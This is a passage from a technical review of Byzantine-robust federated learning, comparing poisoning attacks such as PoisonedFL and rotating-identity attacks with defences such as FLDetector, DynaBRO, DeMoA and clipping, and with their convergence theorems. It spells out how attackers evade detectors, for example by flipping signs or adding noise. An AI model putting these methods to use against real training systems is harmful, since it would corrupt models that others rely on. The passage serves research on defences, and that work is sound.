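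The main tests had 1,200 honest workers and 240 fake ones, so one sixth of the workers were Byzantine. The server chose a tenth of all workers at random in each round, and workers trained on their own data for an epoch before sending the change in their model. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10, where random guessing is wrong 90% of the time.

| Defence | No attack | Strongest of seven older attacks | PoisonedFL |
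|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 34.8% | 45.0% | 90.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 34.5% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7% | 67.7% | 90.0% |
| Norm Bound (gives every message the same maximum length) | 35.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| FLTrust (compares messages with an update from clean server data) | 34.8% | 46.5% | 88.8% |
| FLAME (clusters messages by direction) | 37.5% | 43.3% | 80.1% |
| FLCert (ten models vote) | 37.9% | 61.6% | 90.0% |
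| FLDetector (tests workers over several rounds) | 34.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Across five datasets and nine methods, including plain averaging, PoisonedFL reduced the model to random guessing or worse in 29 of 45 cases. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, it moved the model 657 units under the trimmed mean, while no older attack moved it more than 61, and 99.95% of the parameters moved in the direction the attackers had chosen. The attack of Fang and colleagues moved the model less but did more harm in that setting, with an error of 70.0% compared with 53.9% for PoisonedFL. FLAME held the error on Purchase to 28.1%.

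Xie, Fang and Gong argue that all seven older attacks are weak because their effects cancel out between rounds. This can't explain the weakness of A Little Is Enough, whose direction hardly changes. It raised the error under the trimmed mean only from 34.7% to 35.2%, probably because its shift of 0.74 standard deviations was too small to matter with so few attackers. PoisonedFL combines a fixed direction with messages that can be several times as long as the model's last step.

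Attackers can also use feedback to do a chosen amount of damage. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) presents an attack that steers the model towards a preset drop in performance, which is less conspicuous than ruining the model.

### Detectors that look for consistency

FLDetector, by Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), uses each worker's history to predict its next message. If worker i sent gᵢ in the last round and the model has since moved by Δx, the prediction is

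gᵢ + HΔx,

where H approximates the curvature of the loss. The server estimates H from earlier rounds with L-BFGS, a standard method that avoids computing the full matrix. Each worker's score is the distance between its predicted and actual messages, averaged over recent rounds. If the scores fall into distinct groups, the server flags the workers in the group with the larger scores. The idea is that an honest worker's messages all come from one dataset and so change in a predictable way, while an attacker's do not.

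Attackers who push in a fixed direction pass this test because their messages are easy to predict. On all five datasets, FLDetector classified every PoisonedFL attacker as honest.

Some attacks that don't plan over many rounds also defeated FLDetector. Xie, Fang and Gong ran it for 300 rounds on MNIST, removed the workers it flagged and retrained the model with the median. The error was 4.7% against the attack of Fang and colleagues, the same as without an attack, but 99.7% against Min-Sum. Min-Sum sends messages whose total distance from the honest messages is no greater than that of some honest message. The median alone had an error of 6.3% against Min-Sum, so FLDetector had presumably removed enough honest workers to leave the attackers in the majority.

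*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector often failed to identify attackers because clients' data were unequal. It proposes investigating after training instead, using stored checkpoints and an input that the finished model gets wrong. In its tests, this method identified the attackers almost perfectly, but only after they had damaged the model.

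Xie, Fang and Gong also tried detectors designed for their own attack. One counted how often the signs in each worker's messages flipped and flagged the workers with the fewest flips. This is nearly the opposite of FLDetector's test, since it flags workers for being consistent. It caught the original attack, but failed once the attackers reversed more than about 8% of their signs at random in each round and made those entries tiny. The other entries still pushed in the fixed direction, and the attack did not drift because the flips did not carry over from one round to the next.

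Another detector looked for workers whose messages were unusually alike, and the attackers evaded it by adding independent noise. Both tricks would work less well against a filter that adds up each worker's messages over time, such as SafeguardSGD, because the noise would mostly cancel in the total, leaving the fixed direction. Xie, Fang and Gong did not test such a filter. With unequal data, it would also have to allow for honest workers' totals drifting apart.

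Other detectors use longer or richer histories. *Long-Short History Of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta and colleagues, 2022) compares short and long histories of each worker's gradients and reports detecting malicious workers when they make up as much as 47.5% of the total. FLANDERS, from *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks via Multidimensional Time Series* (Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues), treats the workers' successive models as a time series and filters out anomalies. It is meant to work even when most workers are malicious. Like FLDetector, an anomaly detector may have trouble with an attacker that is more regular than the honest workers.

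In Bant, a newer defence by Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2026), the server tests each gradient on a small dataset of its own and gives more weight to workers whose gradients reduce the loss. It averages these weights over time so that an honest worker does not lose its influence after one bad sample. Molodtsov and colleagues point out that this also lets an attacker that has built up a high weight keep much of it when it starts to attack. Bant therefore ignores any gradient that fails the current round's test, whatever the worker's weight. A second version, AutoBant, stores no weights and chooses new ones in each round to minimise the loss on the server's data.

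Their analysis needs only one reliably honest worker, but leaves an error that depends on how much the workers' data differ and how small the server's dataset is. The test also leaves some room for attack, since a gradient can reduce the loss slightly while pushing the model in another direction. PoisonedFL broke FLTrust, which also had clean data on the server.

### What the convergence theorems promised

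At first sight, the relocated attack refutes the theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues that worker momentum with centred clipping converges. The experiments differ from the theorem in several ways, however:

| | Theorem for centred clipping | Relocated attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine fraction | At most 10% | 20% in the main tests | About 17% |
| Honest data | Equal | Equal or unequal | Mostly unequal |
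| Clipping radius | Set from the noise in the messages | Fixed at 0.1 or 1 | No centred clipping |
| Worker momentum | α shrinks with the step size in longer runs | β fixed at 0, 0.9 or 0.99 | None |
| Workers in each round | All | All | A tenth in the main tests |
| Measure of success | Small average gradient | Test accuracy | Test error |

The poisoned reference is not a gap in the proof. The single-pass bound, δ(8B² + 22ρ²), already allows for an error B in the reference (ρ is the typical distance between two honest messages). If the result becomes the next reference and the honest average barely moves, the bound settles at

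22δρ²/(1 − 8δ),

which is 1.3ρ² for δ = 0.04 and 11ρ² for δ = 0.1. From δ = 1/8 it no longer settles at all, so this argument promises nothing for five attackers among 25. The estimate of e ≈ 0.26s for a small radius is a squared error of only about 0.03ρ², far less than the proof allows even at 10%.

The radius departs more seriously from the theorem, in which τ is proportional to ρ, and ρ falls by a factor of about three when β rises from 0.9 to 0.99. Özfatura and colleagues left τ unchanged, which gave the attackers more room than the theorem's radius would have allowed. They relied on the 2021 finding that the choice of radius made little difference, but the tests behind that finding did not use momentum. With β = 0.99 and unequal data, a radius of 0.1 prevented the model from learning properly even without attackers, and radii of 10 or more made training more likely to diverge. The attack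 therefore refutes the practical advice that the radius hardly matters, but it does not refute the theorem.

Some of the tests did meet the theorem's conditions on data and Byzantine fraction. With equal data, τ = 1 and β = 0.99, accuracy under the relocated attack was 85.1% with one attacker among 25 and 79.6% with two, compared with about 86% under other attacks in both cases. Momentum helped a great deal, since a single attacker reduced accuracy to 60.4% without it, but two attackers still did noticeable harm.

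Even this does not contradict the theorem, which describes how the average squared gradient falls as runs get longer. Its constants are too large to guarantee anything in a run of 6,250 rounds. Özfatura and colleagues conclude from the training loss that their attack drives models to saddle points. The gradient is zero at a saddle point, so a model could stop there and still satisfy the theorem. To challenge the guarantee, an experiment would have to show that the gradient stops shrinking as runs get longer and the step size, α and τ are all reduced together.

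The experiments with PoisonedFL are further from the theorem's conditions, since none of the eight defences tested uses worker momentum. MultiKrum, the median and the trimmed mean are memoryless, so the lower bound of 2021 had already ruled out a guarantee for them. The attack reduced models to the accuracy of random guessing even when the honest workers' data were alike, so unequal data do not explain its success. FLCert has a guarantee against any attack, but only while most of its ten groups contain no attacker. The 240 fake workers were spread at random, so almost certainly every group contained some and the guarantee did not apply.

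Norm Bound is the closest of the eight defences to centred clipping, and amounts to the same rule with the reference fixed at zero. Its limit was the average length of an honest message, so the attackers could send messages of that length in every round. If nothing pulled the model back, a sixth of the workers could move it by 1,000 such lengths in 6,000 rounds. Centred clipping with worker momentum would restrict the attackers much more if its radius followed the spread of the honest messages, but Xie, Fang and Gong did not test that combination.

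## 2021 to 2026: attackers who change identity and workers who come and go

Defences that keep a history of each worker assume that a worker's past messages are evidence about its present ones. Karimireddy and colleagues noted in 2021 that this assumption fails if different workers can be Byzantine in every round. Their lower bound for memoryless methods then applies to every method, so keeping records cannot make training converge.

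The proof needs only a small change. The server could tell the two worlds apart only by keeping a record for each worker. If the attackers can take over new workers at random every round, they can spread the false outliers over all 200 workers in the example. Each worker then sends about 33 outliers in 1,000 rounds, as in the honest world, so the records match in both worlds.

Most proofs avoid this problem by assuming that the Byzantine set is fixed for the whole run. In 2024, Dorfman and colleagues asked what happens when the set changes, but not constantly.

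### Old lies in a worker's momentum

A worker that turns honest still sends an average that contains its old gradients. If its message had an error of v when it stopped lying, the error k rounds later is βᵏv. At β = 0.99, the error takes 69 rounds to halve and about 460 to fall to 1%. At β = 0.9, it takes seven rounds to halve and 44 to fall to 1%.

A brief fault can do lasting damage. Suppose a worker at β = 0.99 computes one gradient that is 1,000 times too long. The worker's running average gives that gradient a weight of 1%, so its message is wrong by ten gradient lengths, and 230 rounds later it is still wrong by one. An attacker who controls a single worker at a time could do this to 13 of 25 workers in 13 rounds. Only 4% of the workers would be Byzantine in each of those rounds, but most of the messages would be wrong for hundreds of rounds afterwards.

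### A rotating attacker among three workers

Dorfman and colleagues built a more careful attack on three workers, one of which is Byzantine in any round. Let b be the error in a worker's message and u the error that the attacker adds to its gradient. Then

b ← (1 − α)b + αu,

with u = 0 while the worker is honest. The attacker divides each cycle of 1/α rounds into three turns, one per worker:

1. In the first round of a turn, it adds an error large enough to raise b to v at once.
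2. For the rest of the turn it adds v, which holds b at v.
3. It moves to the next worker, and the error in the old worker's message starts to fade.

At β = 0.99 a turn lasts 33 rounds. By the time a worker's next turn begins, its error has faded to about 0.52v, and the attacker needs a gradient error of about 49v to bring it back to v. The server receives only the running average, in which the 49v appears as a jump of about half of v. The published formula applies this larger gradient error only when the first worker's turn comes round again, but the other two workers need it as well.

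The table gives the error in each message at the end of a turn, and the error that would pass to the median if there were no noise.

| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 is always Byzantine | v | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotating, end of worker 1's turn | v | 0.52v | 0.72v | 0.72v |
| Rotating, end of worker 2's turn | 0.72v | v | 0.52v | 0.72v |
| Rotating, end of worker 3's turn | 0.52v | 0.72v | v | 0.72v |

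If α is at most 1/6, the error in every message is at least 0.48v from the second cycle on. The attacker can make v as large as it likes, and no aggregation rule can remove an error that all the messages share. Over a full cycle, the median has an average error of about 0.85v, slightly more than the 0.82v for the plain average. With more than three workers, the attacker can split them into three groups and rotate among the groups.

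Dorfman and colleagues tested the attack on a quadratic loss with two parameters over 3,000 rounds, repeating each setting 20 times. They tried β = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.995, for which the attacker changed workers 999, 90 and 45 times. With a fixed attacker, the final error did not clearly depend on the size of v. With a rotating attacker, the model stopped short of the minimum for every β, and larger attacks left it further away. For their loss, a constant error of 0.85v would leave an excess loss of about 0.06 for the weakest attack and 6 for the strongest.

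The attacker needs about 3αT changes, so more momentum (a smaller α) means fewer changes. In the convergence proofs for worker momentum, α is proportional to 1/√T, so the attacker needs on the order of √T changes. At T = 10,000 and α = 0.01, this is about 300.

### DynaBRO

The alternative that Dorfman and colleagues propose, DynaBRO, gets its averaging from large batches inside a round and carries nothing about individual workers into the next. It starts from the estimator described earlier as a cheap substitute for large batches, which updates the model with

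a(1) + 2^J · [a(2^J) − a(2^(J−1))],

where J is random and a(N) is the robust aggregate of batches of N gradients. This is a multi-level Monte Carlo estimator, a technique from the simulation of random processes.

Suppose the expected squared error of a(N) is at most s²/N. For a rule with robustness coefficient κ and a fixed Byzantine set, this holds with s² = 2σ²(κ + 1/n). The estimator then has

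- a bias of at most s√(2/T),
- a variance of at most 14s² log₂T, and
- an average cost of at most 1 + 1.5 log₂T gradients per worker.

The bias is that of the largest batch's aggregate. The variance grows only logarithmically with T because large values of J are rare and give accurate aggregates. The server multiplies the squared difference by 4^J, but the squared difference is of order s²/2^J and that value of J occurs with probability 2^−J, so each of the log₂T levels contributes a term of order s². At T = 1,000, the bias is at most 0.045s and the variance at most 140s², compared with a squared error of at most s² for a single aggregate a(1).

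DynaBRO's guarantee is unaffected if identities change only between rounds, even after every round. This is consistent with the lower bound, because the proof of that bound assumes that the server receives one gradient per worker in each round. DynaBRO's rounds are longer, and its guarantee holds only if a worker stays honest for a whole batch.

A change in the middle of a round is more dangerous. A worker may compute the first 256 gradients of a batch honestly and then send false ones, and if many workers do this in turn, most of the batch averages can be wrong. The server would multiply the resulting error by 512. DynaBRO therefore has a fail-safe filter, which accepts the correction only if

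‖a(2^J) − a(2^(J−1))‖ ≤ (1 + √2)√γ · CM/√(2^J),

where M is the largest possible noise in an honest gradient, γ = 2κ + 1/n and C = √(8 log(16n²T)). Otherwise the server uses a(1). With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, the best possible rule and T = 10,000, the limit is about 25M/√(2^J), or 1.1M for a batch of 512. Two honest gradients at the same point can never differ by more than 2M, so for batches of 128 or fewer the filter rejects only differences that honest workers could not produce at all.

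Write K for the number of rounds in which identities change part-way through. Up to logarithmic factors, the average squared gradient is at most of order

M√(LFγ/T) + M²γK/T,

where F is again the excess loss at the start. The second term is no larger than the first as long as K is at most of order √(T/γ), so up to that point the changes do not slow convergence. Ignoring M, L, F and the logarithms, this allows about 120 such rounds out of 10,000 in the example, or 1,200 out of a million. With more of them, training still converges if K grows more slowly than T. If identities change inside every round, K = T and the second term stays at M²γ, as the lower bound suggests it must.

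The constants are large. With M, L and F all equal to 1, the first term is about 4 after 10,000 rounds, which is too large to guarantee anything, and it is still above 0.5 after a million rounds.

The theorem also needs stronger assumptions than the one for worker momentum. The noise in honest workers' gradients must never exceed M, as in ByzantineSGD, whereas worker momentum needs only bounded variance. Dorfman and colleagues write that the analysis could extend to noise with Gaussian-like tails. All workers must draw on the same data, and applying the method directly when their data differ gives bounds that are not optimal. Attackers who know J can still disrupt the cancellation between batch sizes. The server could probably prevent this by requesting more gradients without announcing when it will stop, because workers in DynaBRO send their gradients one at a time.

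A second version replaces the general aggregation rule with a median-filtered mean. The server looks for a message that has more than half of all messages within a set distance of it, then averages all messages within twice that distance. If there is no such message, it outputs zero. With bounded noise, the attackers' contribution to the squared error is of order δ², whereas general rules guarantee only order δ. This version also sets its own step size by dividing a constant by the square root of the sum of all squared update lengths so far, so the server needs to know M but not δ or L. But it tolerates identity changes in fewer rounds before the rate worsens, on the order of √((δ² + 1/n)T), or about 28 of 10,000 in the example. Dorfman and colleagues leave open whether any method that adapts in this way must be less robust to identity changes.

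### How far back each method looks

Dorfman and colleagues compare methods by how much history influences an update, and so by how long an attacker has to contaminate a record before moving on:

| Method | Length of history | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByzantineSGD | T | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| SafeguardSGD | T^(5/8) | 316 | 5,623 |
| Worker momentum | √T | 100 | 1,000 |
| DynaBRO | log T, on average | 13 | 20 |

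The entries leave out constant factors. The first three rows are measured in rounds, and the last in a worker's gradients within one round. SafeguardSGD can tolerate changes that fall between its windows, but an attacker has no reason to wait for a window to end. DynaBRO's short history requires extra computation, on the order of T log T gradients per worker, compared with T for the other three methods.

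### Tests with switching attackers

On MNIST, Dorfman and colleagues made eight of 17 workers Byzantine and either kept the same eight throughout or drew a new set every 5, 10, 20 or 100 rounds. The attackers reversed their gradients and the server used the trimmed mean. DynaBRO's final accuracy was about the same at every switching rate. Worker momentum at β = 0.99 failed even when the set changed only every 100 rounds. At β = 0.9 it performed well with changes every 20 rounds and slightly outperformed DynaBRO with changes every 100. Momentum did little better than guessing when the time between changes was shorter than the average's memory, which is about 1/(1 − β) rounds.

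Roughly, the collapse happens because fast identity changes make every worker spend about 8/17 of its time reversing gradients. Each worker's average then tends towards (9 − 8)/17, or 0.06, times the true gradient. All 17 messages are equally bad, so the trimmed mean has no outliers to remove, and the attackers have the same influence as they would over a plain average.

That influence depends on the attack. The general pattern was the same when the attackers used A Little Is Enough against the geometric median, but momentum at β = 0.9 still did reasonably well with changes every five rounds.

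The CIFAR-10 tests used 25 workers and median aggregation, and the attackers sent −0.1 times the honest average. In each round, every worker had a small chance of becoming Byzantine for a fixed number of rounds. With a 1% chance and ten rounds, about a tenth of the workers were Byzantine at a time, and momentum at β = 0.9 did slightly better than DynaBRO. With a 1% chance and 50 rounds, or a 5% chance and ten rounds, a third or more of the workers were Byzantine at a time, and DynaBRO did clearly better. One set of runs allowed up to 18 of the 25 workers to be Byzantine at once. No theorem here covers that many, but capping the number at 12 gave similar results.

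All these comparisons allowed each method the same total number of gradients. They left out the fail-safe filter, and identities changed only between rounds. They therefore support using a short history, but they do not test the harder case, in which identities change within a round.

### When only some workers take part

In federated learning, the share of Byzantine workers can change from round to round even if no attacker changes identity. A server with a million phones cannot wait for all of them, so it samples a few each round, and by chance the sample may contain too many Byzantine workers.

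Suppose 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine and the server draws ten at random. The probability that exactly k of the ten are Byzantine is

C(20, k) · C(80, 10 − k)/C(100, 10),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Byzantine workers among the ten | Probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.15% |
| 6 | 0.35% |
| 7 or more | 0.04% |
| 5 or more | 2.55% |

At least half of the sample is Byzantine in about one round in 39, or about 25 rounds in 1,000. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of at least one outright majority is 98%. In such a round, the attackers can make the median, Krum or any other rule that uses only the ten messages output whatever they want. Worker momentum does not prevent this, because attackers don't have to use it.

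The simplest remedy is to sample more workers. A 2021 method by Data and Diggavi requires at least three times as many participants as there are Byzantine workers in total, or 60 of the 100 in this example.

### Clipping the change in the gradient

Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, allow samples as small as one worker, even if that worker is Byzantine. (Malinovsky is also the first author of *Byzantine-Robust Muon*.) They adapted Byz-VR-MARINA, in which the server keeps an estimate G of the gradient and most rounds only update it. In their version, such a round works as follows:

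1. The server moves the model from x to x′ = x − ηG.
2. A small random group of workers each estimate the change in their gradient, ∇fᵢ(x′) − ∇fᵢ(x), from a few data items.
3. The server shortens any reported change longer than 2L‖x′ − x‖ to that length, combines the results with a robust rule and adds the outcome to G.

L now limits how fast the gradient on each data item can change, so an honest change is never longer than L‖x′ − x‖, and clipping does not alter it. Compressed messages can be longer. If every worker in the group is Byzantine, G changes by at most 2L‖x′ − x‖, provided the rule's output is never longer than its longest input. The model moved a distance of η‖G‖, so this limit equals 2Lη‖G‖. With Lη = 0.01, a group made up entirely of Byzantine workers can change the estimate by at most 2% of its length.

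Small errors of this kind could still build up over many rounds, so with probability p the server discards the old estimate and requests full gradients from a larger group. This group must be large enough for the rule to work even if it includes every Byzantine worker, which means more than 40 workers if 20 of the 100 are Byzantine. The squared gradient falls as 1/T when workers have equal data, but with unequal data it has a floor proportional to ζ²/p, as for Byz-VR-MARINA.

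To test the method, Malinovsky and colleagues designed an attack in which Byzantine workers behave honestly except in rounds when they form a majority of the sample. In those rounds, they send a vector that returns the model to its starting point. The experiment used logistic regression with 20 workers, five of them Byzantine, and sampled four per round, so at least three of the four are Byzantine in 3.2% of rounds. Because the attackers behave honestly the rest of the time, a long record of their messages would contain little evidence against them. These rounds were enough to keep the model at its starting point when clipping was not used. Clipping allowed the model to converge to the exact solution, with less total computation than when all 20 workers took part. A poorly chosen clipping radius slowed convergence but did not stop it.

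Full gradients are expensive for neural networks, and variance reduction of this kind tends not to work well on them. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* includes an analysis without full gradients. For their own neural-network tests, Malinovsky and colleagues applied the clipping to worker momentum instead:

G ← G + Agg(clipped mᵢ − G, over the workers sampled in this round),

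where Agg is the robust rule and the radius is a tunable multiple of the model's last movement. On MNIST, with unequal data and five of 20 workers Byzantine, neither the median nor the geometric median withstood the new attack without clipping. With clipping, training did as well as before or better under all four attacks tested. This version has no convergence proof. It also closely resembles centred clipping, with the previous aggregate as a reference that attackers can recover, but nobody seems to have tested it against attacks aimed at the reference.

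### Delayed momentum aggregation

A server can also prevent a Byzantine majority by including absent workers. In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026), the server stores one vector for each worker and applies the robust rule to all n vectors in every round, including those not updated that round. If 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine, 20% of the vectors come from Byzantine workers, even when all ten workers sampled in a round are Byzantine.

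Their algorithm, DeMoA, samples each worker independently with probability p. The stored vector of a worker that takes part becomes

m ← (1 − αp)m + αg,

and that of an absent worker becomes (1 − αp)m. On average over the sampling, this is ordinary momentum with a weight of αp on the newest gradient. With α = p = 0.1, it behaves like β = 0.99. The stored vector of a worker that has been absent for 50 rounds has shrunk to 61% of its length.

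A simpler design would leave absent workers' vectors unchanged and use the usual factor 1 − α for those that take part. Otsuka and colleagues argue that this is noisier, but their formula for its variance omits a term. If m is the stored average, g is the current gradient, and r is 1 when the worker takes part and 0 otherwise, the simpler design gives m + αr(g − m). Its variance from the sampling is α²p(1 − p)‖g − m‖², which is small whenever m is close to g. The corresponding variance in DeMoA is α²p(1 − p)‖g‖². With equal data, a steady gradient and α = p = 0.1, random participation alone would spread honest workers' DeMoA vectors by about a fifth of the gradient's length. This would make attackers harder to distinguish from honest workers, though the spread would shrink as the gradient does.

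Stored vectors are useful only if the model has not moved far since the workers sent them. When a tenth of the workers take part in each round (p = 0.1), a worker's last contribution is nine rounds old on average. The convergence theorem therefore limits the step size to a multiple of p, so the largest permitted step is at most a tenth as long as with full participation.

Otsuka and colleagues report that DeMoA had the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 when 20% of the workers were Byzantine and only 10% took part, a setting in which existing methods failed. An earlier version of the paper tested the simpler design on MNIST, with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and p = 0.5. That design had the highest final accuracy under all six attacks. Robust rules applied only to the sampled workers diverged after about three epochs, with or without momentum. The clipped-momentum method of Malinovsky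 and colleagues kept working, but it was competitive only with a carefully chosen radius, and without attackers it was the worst of the methods tested.

The paper attributes the divergence to rounds with a Byzantine majority. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because at p = 0.5 such a majority occurs only about once in 2,200 rounds and the runs lasted 300. But the Byzantine share of the sample exceeds a third in about 4% of rounds, which may be too much for some rules. Centred clipping, for example, has a guarantee only for Byzantine shares up to 10%.

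The method depends heavily on fixed identities. With α = p = 0.1, a worker's old gradients fade over about 100 rounds, rather than the ten it would take if the worker took part in every round. A rotating attacker would have correspondingly longer to contaminate a majority of the stored vectors. Storage also limits the method. ResNet-18 has 11 million parameters, which take up 44 megabytes at four bytes each, so the server needs 44 gigabytes for a thousand workers and 44 terabytes for a million.

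### Registration and hidden messages

Any limit on the share of Byzantine workers holds only if attackers cannot easily add workers. If 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine and the attacker controlling them can open 60 more accounts, half of the workers are Byzantine and no robust rule can help. Free accounts also make permanent removal pointless, since an attacker that a filter excludes after 150 rounds can return under a new name with a clean record. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the server register all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification. That would stop attackers from inventing workers, but it would not stop the rotating attack, which only requires breaking into registered ones.

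Protecting workers' privacy can conflict with keeping records about them. Under secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols for federated learning, workers mask their messages so that the server can recover only the sum. The server therefore cannot compare messages as Krum does, keep running totals for each worker as SafeguardSGD does or store vectors as DeMoA does. Worker momentum is more compatible with secure aggregation because each worker keeps its own history.

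The server still needs a robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues state that centred clipping is compatible with secure aggregation, but they do not give a protocol. Their claim is plausible because the rule's output is a sum with one term per worker, and each term depends only on that worker's message and a reference that everyone can know. Workers could therefore clip their own messages before masking them. But Byzantine workers can skip the clipping, as Malinovsky and colleagues point out about their own method, so the protocol would also need a proof that each hidden deviation from the reference is no longer than τ.

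A server with its own trustworthy data can work without stable identities. Molodtsov and colleagues analyse Bant in a setting where the honest and Byzantine sets may change in every round. The lower bound does not rule this out, because it does not cover servers with their own data. But the server has to see each gradient separately to test it, so secure aggregation would be an obstacle here too.
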